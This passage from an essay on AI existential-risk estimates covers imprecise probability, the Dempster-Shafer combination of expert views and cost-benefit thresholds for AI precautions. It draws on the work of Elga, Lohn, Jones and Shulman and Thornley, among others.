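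Dana's comparisons also suggest that she has no exact credence. She couldn't say whether the catastrophe was more likely than four heads in a row (6 per cent), or whether it was more likely than a double six (3 per cent). If she had considered it exactly as likely as four heads, she would have had to call it more likely than a double six. She may instead have an exact credence that she can't find by introspection. Joyce's argument doesn't depend on ruling that out, because it concerns what her evidence justifies rather than what she actually believes.

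### Evidence that widens an interval

More evidence can make an imprecise belief less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose every member of Dana's committee gives a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous aims, but they disagree about how to read a test the developer is about to run. One member trusts the test. Another suspects that a model with dangerous aims would behave well in it, while a harmless one would make mistakes. Either result would move these two members' estimates in opposite directions, so the committee's range would widen.

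| | Trusting member | Suspicious member |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmless model behaves well | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that a dangerous model behaves well | 30% | 95% |
| Probability of dangerous aims before the test | 10% | 10% |
| **After good behaviour** | **3.6%** | **15.0%** |
| **After bad behaviour** | **43.8%** | **1.4%** |

Dana starts with a probability of exactly 10 per cent. If the model behaves well in the test, her estimate becomes a range of 3.6 to 15 per cent, and if it behaves badly, a range of 1.4 to 44 per cent. She therefore knows in advance that the test will leave her less certain.

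The philosopher Roger White devised a more extreme case. Somebody writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it isn't, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of the statement. Your credence in heads was exactly 50 per cent and is now anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up.

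White thinks this is absurd, since you seem to have learned nothing about the toss. The best reply is that no member of the committee has made a mistake. Two experts who agreed on 10 per cent and read the same test in opposite ways would diverge just as Dana's committee does. Her interval after the test fairly describes a test that nobody knows how to interpret, and some tests of AI systems may be like that. But dilation creates two problems for people who use intervals. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with exact credences, and dilation undermines this result for someone with an interval. Dilation also makes the width of an interval a poor measure of how much evidence a person has.

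### Intervals that hardly move

A very wide interval has the opposite problem, because evidence may barely change it. The table shows how several intervals change after a finding that is 100 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

| Interval before | Interval after |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 50% to 92% |
| 1% to 99% | 50% to 99.99% |
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 9% to 99.999% |
| 0.0001% to 99.9999% | 0.01% to 99.999999% |
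| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Someone who starts with an interval of 0 to 100 per cent can't learn anything from a finding of this kind, because however strong the finding is, some starting probabilities in the interval are low enough to stay near zero. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and it affects anyone who tries to respect every published view of AI risk. Suppose an interval runs from the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent to Yudkowsky's 95 per cent, treating both as estimates of the same outcome. Raising the lower end to 10 per cent would take evidence that is 29 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and that evidence would also raise the upper end to 99.8 per cent.

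Peter Walley, a statistician who wrote a standard book on imprecise probability, accepted that a 0 to 100 interval is useless in practice and recommended starting from a slightly narrower one. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that nobody ever needs to start from total ignorance. But a narrower starting interval excludes some credences, and if the evidence doesn't rule them out, it is hard to say what does. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes that ways of escaping inertia seem to conflict with the principle that beliefs should reflect only evidence, which was the reason for using intervals. Vallinder discusses this difficulty in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia credits him with suggesting that it is quite general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences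 avoids it. For AI risk, Dana's solution seems reasonable, because she gave reasons for the bands she dropped and others can dispute those reasons.

Intervals are also hard to score. Tournaments score ordinary forecasts with strictly proper rules, which reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually hold. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem showing that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, so a tournament can't reward honest intervals in the same way.

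### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact credences, because nobody can explain how she should act on an interval of probabilities. He imagines someone who gives a claim H, such as rain tomorrow, a probability of 10 to 80 per cent. She cares only about money and knows that she will get two offers in quick succession, learning nothing about H in between.

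| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain if H is 10% likely | Expected gain if H is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A person with an exact credence never refuses both bets. She gains on average from Bet A if H is less than 60 per cent likely and from Bet B if it is more than 40 per cent likely, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if her credence is an interval from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet looks good to some members of the committee and bad to others, so it seems reasonable to refuse either one. If she refuses both, she gives up the $5 guaranteed by taking both.

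She could avoid this by betting as if her credence were the middle of the interval, 45 per cent. She would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga objects that if her evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it can't justify a price of exactly $45 either.

Alternatively, refusing Bet A might narrow her interval to 60 to 80 per cent, so that she accepts Bet B. But then her opinion about rain would depend on her own actions, and she could become confident of rain by choosing to wear a raincoat. She might instead plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A, or judge the two choices together as a sequence. Elga replies that once Bet A is gone, Bet B offers her the same money as if nobody had offered her Bet A. Since she cares only about money, the earlier offer shouldn't matter.

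There are good replies to this argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that it does not rule out one decision rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead knows that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, and the two together guarantee her $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected gain is negative, and end with nothing. So she accepts both. But the rule has odd results elsewhere, and can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information.

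Chandler complains that Elga values each bet as if the other didn't exist, although the person knows about both in advance. He also points out that Elga invites readers to agree with his main premise, that refusing both is irrational, but gives no argument for it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions are too strong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they defend rules which merely permit refusing both. They add that the same reasoning would prove that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if an imprecise credence is vague in the way that "tall" is vague.

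Elga's bets show a danger in making decisions one at a time, though they don't prove that intervals are irrational. A government might refuse to pay for a precaution because the risk from AI could be tiny, then refuse to relax a restriction because the risk could be large, even if doing both would leave the country better off in either case.

His conclusion also doesn't require people to agree. He allows that the same evidence might permit several exact credences, so one researcher could rationally hold 5 per cent and another 20, though each would still need an exact number.

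### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes another way to express ignorance. He draws on evidence theory, which measures the support for a claim separately from the support against it. Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 1976 book, building on work by Arthur Dempster.

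In Lohn's example, someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so her Belief that she will roll a star is 1/6. Two are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, the share of faces that have or could have one. If she has to give a probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star.

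Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add to one: support for the claim, support against it, and ignorance. For the die, this triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

On this method, two experts who both say there is a 25 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe could differ greatly in how much they think they know. If an expert assigns [0.25, 0.75, 0], she thinks she knows everything relevant, and her Belief and Plausibility are both 25 per cent. If she assigns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], she has almost no evidence either way. Her Belief is 0.1 per cent and her Plausibility is 99.7 per cent, but the probability is still 0.001 ÷ 0.004, or 25 per cent. Lohn is right that a government should want to know which of these an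 expert means.

The weak point in the method of Philippe Smets, a Belgian statistician who developed one of the main versions of evidence theory, is how it converts ignorance into probability. He divided the ignorance equally between the possible outcomes, so with two outcomes, the probability of a claim is the support for it plus half the ignorance.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, Lohn | Probability, Smets |
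|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn offers the last triplet for experts who say "probability" when they mean Belief. Putting it through his formula would give catastrophe a probability of 1, even though the expert has only modest evidence for it, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. Smets's method also has problems. It divides ignorance equally between the outcomes, so a danger about which almost nothing is known gets a probability of about one half. Neither formula is simply correct, because an ignorant person has no facts on which to base the division.

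The choice of formula for converting a triplet into a single probability affects one of Lohn's claims. He notes that the sceptics and the worried in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who put the probability of catastrophe at about 0.1 and 25 per cent, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], differing only in the second number, the weight against catastrophe, and the third, their ignorance. Smets's formula converts those triplets to about 25 and 50 per cent, which reduces the 250-fold gap to a factor of two. Lohn presents the triplets only as a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

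### Combining two experts

Lohn then combines the estimates of two invented experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident that there will be a catastrophe. In one version, both assign all their remaining confidence to there being no catastrophe and none to ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0].

1. Multiply the numbers on which they agree. For catastrophe that is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and against it 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
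2. Multiply the numbers on which they conflict, and add the results: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.
3. Under Dempster's rule, drop the conflict and divide what is left by 1 − 0.29. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0].
4. Under Yager's rule, count the conflict as ignorance. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2 per cent, while Yager's gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. The gap comes entirely from how they handle the 0.29 assigned to conflicting combinations. Dempster's rule excludes these combinations as impossible and scales up the rest, while Yager's treats them as a sign that the experts know less than they think.

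What the experts meant by 15 and 20 per cent matters even more than the rule.

| The rest of each expert's 100 per cent is | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As in the top row, but the analyst gives each expert 30% reliability | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
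| As in the top row, but the analyst gives each expert 30% reliability | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15 and 20 per cent into 4.2 per cent, which is lower than either. This is because, when there is no ignorance, the rule gives the same result as starting at 50 per cent and treating each expert's estimate as an independent reason to go lower. If both experts had instead started at 10 per cent and found separate evidence that raised their estimates to 15 and 20, the ordinary rules of probability would put the combined risk at about 28 per cent.

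A simpler test uses Lohn's own die. Suppose two people have each seen all six faces, only one of which has a star, so each holds [1/6, 5/6, 0]. Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 1/26, or 3.8 per cent, though the chance of a star is 1/6. Yager's rule gives a conflict of 28 per cent, though the two people agree completely. Both rules are meant for separate pieces of evidence about a fixed fact, such as who committed a murder. They give wrong results here because the two people share their evidence and the roll is random.

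For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's number to a power and multiplies the results. With no ignorance and equal weights, it is the geometric mean of odds, so it gives 1/6 for the die and about 17 per cent for the experts at 15 and 20 per cent. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so logarithmic pooling is usually the safer choice.

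### Where the rules break down

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, found a paradox in Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 99 per cent chance of meningitis and a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99 per cent chance of concussion and a 1 per cent chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, and the rule multiplies their probabilities for it to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It discards every other combination as conflicting and rescales what is left to total 1, which means dividing 0.0001 by itself. The result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

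Defenders reply that if neither doctor could be wrong, a tumour would be the only possibility left. Allowing for some unreliability in the doctors largely solves the problem. If the analyst first gives each doctor a 10 per cent chance of being uninformative, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 47 per cent each and the tumour 1 per cent.

That repair helps less when the experts strongly disagree about AI. Suppose one is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe, the other is 99 per cent sure there won't be one, and each admits 1 per cent ignorance. Dempster's rule assigns 0.4975 to catastrophe, 0.4975 to no catastrophe and 0.005 to ignorance, as if we knew almost for certain that the chance was even. Yager's rule assigns 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which much better describes what an outsider has learned.

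Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, made the more basic objection that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, whereas a decision-maker needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. Lohn quotes him as granting that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the same 1990 paper, Pearl argued that updating such beliefs can produce results nobody should base decisions on.

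The three prisoners puzzle shows how Dempster's rule can go wrong. A governor has picked one of three prisoners at random to be spared. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names B. If A is the one spared, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Dempster's rule raises A's Belief that he will be spared from 1/3 to 1/2. It would do the same if the guard named C, so A could raise his Belief without asking. Updating a set of exact credences gives an interval of 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard chooses. This is dilation, but the interval includes 1/3, the right answer if the guard chooses at random.

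Plausibility can also mislead a government, because any outcome that nobody has evidence against scores highly. Lohn expects the high ignorance about AI to produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures for catastrophe, which could motivate stronger policies. But with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], avoiding catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.9 per cent, slightly higher than that of catastrophe.

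Lohn admits that the rules' varied results are an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". An expert who can't defend 10 per cent as a probability will find it no easier to defend 0.001 as support and 0.996 as ignorance. He thinks the new figures might be less accurate than probabilities because forecasters have had less practice with them, or they might be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether she is right. His main aim is clearer communication.

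For that purpose, his practical advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Dana could cite the lack of a reliable method of control as evidence for it, and the chance to learn from weaker systems' failures as evidence against it. A minister could check both claims with other experts, which she couldn't do with a triplet.

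## When the exact number does not change the decision

A minister who asks several experts for their p(doom) may get answers from 0.1 to 50 per cent. How much that spread matters depends on the decision she faces. For some precautions, every figure in the range leads to the same choice.

Suppose a precaution costs C. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, p its probability without the precaution, and r the fraction of that probability the precaution would remove. The precaution lowers the probability by p × r, so on average it prevents a loss of p × r × L. It is worth taking if that exceeds the cost, which means

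p > C ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The minister only has to judge whether p is above or below it.

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, and value each life at $1 million, so that L is $8,200 trillion. The two precautions are a research programme and a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. The halt would cost a little under half of the world's annual economic output.

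| | Research programme | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $10 billion | $50 trillion |
| Fraction of the risk removed (r) | 1% | 50% |
| Loss prevented if catastrophe were otherwise certain (r × L) | $82 trillion | $4,100 trillion |
| **Break-even probability** | **0.012%** | **1.2%** |

On these inputs, someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent should support both precautions, and so should someone who puts it at 20. People at 0.1 and 10 per cent should agree on the research and disagree about the halt. The sceptics and the worried in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended at 0.12 and 20 per cent, but even the sceptics' figure is ten times the research programme's break-even point. Dana's range of 1 to 10 per cent also justifies the research, but it doesn't quite settle the halt, whose break-even point is just above 1 per cent.

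A precaution can pass this test and still be a worse choice than a cheaper one. Suppose a shorter pause would cost $5 trillion and remove 30 per cent of the risk. It would break even at a p of 0.2 per cent. The full halt would cost another $45 trillion and remove another 20 per cent of the original risk, so it would be worth the extra money only if p is above 2.7 per cent. The person who puts p at 2 per cent should now choose the pause, and the person who puts it at 20 per cent should choose the halt.

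The break-even probabilities also depend on the value assigned to a life. At $10 million, which is closer to what American agencies use, both fall to a tenth of their values in the table, and the person who estimates 0.1 per cent comes close to supporting the halt. With a large enough L, the formula would justify almost any expense at almost any probability, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

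### What the precaution would achieve

The table's figures for the share of risk removed, 1 per cent for the research and 50 per cent for the halt, are at least as doubtful as any estimate of p(doom). If the research removes only 0.01 per cent of the risk, it breaks even at a p(doom) of 1.2 per cent, the same as the halt. If it removes 0.001 per cent, it breaks even at 12 per cent. The halt also breaks even at 12 per cent if it drives development into secret laboratories and removes only 5 per cent of the risk. Safety research could even increase the risk, for instance by making AI more useful and speeding up its development. In that case r is negative and no value of p justifies the programme.

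The mathematician Timothy Gowers faced this kind of decision when another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited him to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was less worried about extinction than Tsimerman, but he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

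That is 0.001 × 8.2 billion, so he must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent has to believe that mathematicians can remove a hundredth of it. Somebody at 1 per cent has to believe they can remove a tenth, and for somebody at 0.05 per cent such a cut is impossible. If mathematicians instead removed 0.1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, they would save 820,000 lives in expectation. That would still be worth $820 billion at $1 million each, far more than a mathematics institute is likely to spend. Gowers's conclusion therefore survives a much smaller effect than the one he assumes, though not an arbitrarily small one. (Tsimerman himself thinks that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term.)

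An analyst who is unsure about both p and r also has to consider whether they are correlated. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 1 per cent and research removes a tenth of it. If it is hard, the risk is 40 per cent and research removes a thousandth of it.

| | Risk (p) | Fraction removed (r) | Reduction in risk (p × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 10% | 0.10 points |
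| Alignment is hard | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04 points |
| **Average** | **20.5%** | **5.05%** | **0.07 points** |

Multiplying the average risk by the average fraction gives just over 1 percentage point, about fifteen times the true figure of 0.07, because the research removes a larger fraction of the risk where the risk is lower. A government that multiplies an expert's p(doom) by her estimate of the fraction a research programme would remove can therefore get a misleading answer, even if both estimates are right.

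### Counting only people now alive

Many arguments for reducing existential risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a government can ignore those people and still conclude that it spends too little on preventing catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

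1. They assume that the package lowers the probability of such a catastrophe within the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
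4. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. Most of the assumptions are cautious. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the Department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

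The argument depends on the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call that a low bar, and it may be, but the claim rests on judgement rather than measurement. To break even, the package would have to cut the risk by about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the total risk over the decade, which Shulman and Thornley take to be about 1.85 per cent. A reader who puts the total risk below 0.06 per cent can't agree that the package is worth its cost, however well it works.

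Only about $10 billion of the package is for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000. This figure is more useful in a debate about AI than the one for the whole package, because most of the $400 billion goes on defences against disease.

Shulman and Thornley give an argument for pandemic defences that doesn't require estimating the probability of anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent would justify spending $32 billion a year, which is more than the defences cost. Some precautions against AI can be justified in a similar way. If better computer security saves more money by preventing ordinary fraud than it costs,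 a government can justify buying it without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also leaves out future generations. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP because of a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it infected. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head of $85,000. How much a government should spend, though, depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

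In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, at most half of it can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
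| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk | 0 |

The right amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. By Jones's approximation, this happens in his main case when the risk is below about a third of 1 per cent. Making the spending five times less effective has the same result as making the risk ten times smaller, so arguing only about the risk can't settle how much to spend.

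Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in one third. The average deserves only limited confidence, because Jones chose the ranges himself and nobody has data on how much a trillion dollars of spending would reduce the risk. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

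One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Even a hundredfold increase since then would bring that to only $5 billion. A government that accepts anything like Jones's main case should therefore spend more, whether the best share is 1 per cent or 16, though it may run out of competent researchers long before it reaches either.

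### How much risk faster growth is worth

A halt also means giving up any benefits AI would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. He assumes that the economy would otherwise grow at 2 per cent a year and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000.

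The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. At 2, with Jones's value of life, an average American today is at 6 on a scale where infinite consumption would put her at 7.

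If the alternative were to stay at 6 for ever, infinite wealth would be worth a risk of up to 1 in 7, or 14 per cent, because a 6/7 chance of getting 7 is worth 6. But with Jones's discounting of the future, ordinary growth delivers half of the possible gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 per cent.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rates halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and death rates halved |
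|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

*(Highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction.)*

Two people who agree on every fact about AI, including a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, can reach opposite decisions because one cares more about becoming richer. Jones finds the results at a risk aversion of 1 unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature assumes a higher value.

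Longer lives have a large effect because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With his discounting, this alone makes the future worth a third more, so a society would accept up to a 25 per cent chance of losing everything to get it, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. If the society discounts the future much less, the risk it would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7 to 3 per cent when death rates don't change, but rises to 91 per cent when they halve. Caring more about the future can therefore be a reason to take the gamble, provided that every later generation also gets the longer lives.

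This also affects the hypothetical halt. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million more deaths. Valued at $1 million per life, that is $60 trillion. Adding that to the original $50 trillion cost raises the break-even probability from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent, so the person who estimates a 2 per cent probability should now oppose the halt.

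Jones compares using AI with never using it, and he acknowledges that waiting may be better than either. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, a 4 per cent risk is acceptable in that comparison. But if five years of safety work would cut the risk to 2 per cent, using AI now could be a mistake. In his model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think it is worse, and they should accept less risk than his table shows as acceptable.

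Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question with growth of 30 per cent a year after AI takes over, and their answers are far more extreme. They find that society should accept up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction at a risk aversion of 1, but only 0.28 per cent at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001 per cent at 2. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent is above the limit at 1.5.

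The gap between their results and Jones's comes from how much they assume people already have to lose, and has little to do with AI. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. That number looks like an annual income in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, it makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Replacing 430 with six in their calculation, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Using 0.28 per cent as a limit would be unwise without first deciding whether 430 is a sensible value.

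They also calculate what society should pay to remove the danger. Even at a risk aversion of 1, a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction would justify giving up 87.5 per cent of all consumption every year for ever. That figure assumes the payment removes the whole risk (an r of 100 per cent), and nobody is offering to do that. Their more useful warning is that the choice may fall to a few company heads or political leaders who are unusually willing to gamble, and who may feel that their rivals leave them no alternative. Such people could know the risk exactly and still accept far more of it than the public would.

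### The standard for aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a limit on risk without this weighing. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from a European think tank, finds that government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

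If humanity were a single aircraft that never landed, that limit would allow a risk of about 0.009 per cent over ten years. Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent within a decade is more than a thousand times higher. Over the 78 years from the 2022 tournament to 2100, the limit would allow 0.07 per cent, and the median superforecaster's figure of 0.38 per cent is more than five times that. By this standard, even people who disagree sharply about p(doom) should all find the risk intolerable.

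The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks. The aviation limit applies to the design of an aircraft, and engineers can check whether a design meets it by testing parts and counting failures. A p(doom) covers every developer and every route to disaster, and nobody can check it in that way. A crash also kills a few hundred people, so a limit set in proportion to the number of deaths would be tens of millions of times lower for extinction, and nobody could show by forecasting that they had met it. Finally, if an aircraft fails the test, people can take another one, but if AI could halve death rates, withholding it would also lead to deaths.

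Such a limit usually rests on a deep technical understanding of the system. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that running a nuclear plant legally requires this understanding. AI developers don't have it for their own systems. That is a reason for caution whatever the probability of catastrophe is, and a better one than the ratio of 10 per cent to one in a billion.

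In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a possible limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than tiers based on what a model can do, but harder to apply. A limit on a specific harm is at least narrower than one on p(doom), and for common harms such as fraud, regulators could eventually compare it with actual losses.

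### When a sharper estimate is worth paying for

Better information is worth money only if it could change a decision. Suppose the minister thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 4 per cent. Both are far above the research programme's break-even point of 0.012 per cent, so she should fund it now. She has no reason to pay to find out which figure is right.

The same information would be very valuable in deciding on the halt. Her average estimate is 2.05 per cent, which is above the 1.2 per cent threshold, so she should order the halt if she has to decide today. But there is an even chance that p is really 0.1 per cent, in which case she would be spending $50 trillion to prevent an expected loss of about $4 trillion. A study certain to reveal the truth would let her avoid that $46 trillion net loss, so it would be worth half that amount, or $23 trillion.

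Real studies are less reliable, and their value falls faster than their accuracy.

| Chance that the study is right | Her estimate if it points to 0.1% | Her estimate if it points to 4% | What the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 4% | $23 trillion |
| 80% | 0.88% | 3.2% | $7 trillion |
| 70% | 1.27% | 2.8% | Nothing |

A study that is right 70 per cent of the time would change her estimate considerably, but either result would leave it above 1.2 per cent, so she would still order the halt. Even a perfectly accurate study would come too late if it took five years and the dangerous systems arrived in three.

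In Jones's 2023 paper, a small difference in the estimated risk can change the decision. In a simpler version of his model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a fixed risk of extinction for each year of use. Using AI for another year is worth it as long as annual growth divided by annual risk exceeds the value of a year of life, which starts at six years' consumption and rises as people get richer. The break-even risk today is therefore 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year.

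At a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, people should stop at once. At 1 per cent, with a risk aversion of 1, they should carry on for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Jones says that both yearly risks are made up, and that what we know about AI surely doesn't rule out either. Learning which was right would be very valuable, whereas someone unsure whether the risk is 5 or 20 per cent a year would gain nothing from finding out, because they should stop either way.

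Nobody can currently tell an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, so a government that is unsure about a halt may learn more by studying whether a halt would work than by refining its risk estimate. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, the hypothetical halt is worthwhile if it removes more than about 6 per cent of that risk. Whether it would remove that much depends partly on testable questions, such as whether inspectors could find a large data centre that its owners were trying to hide.

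## Choosing without a single probability, and the case for putting AI safety first

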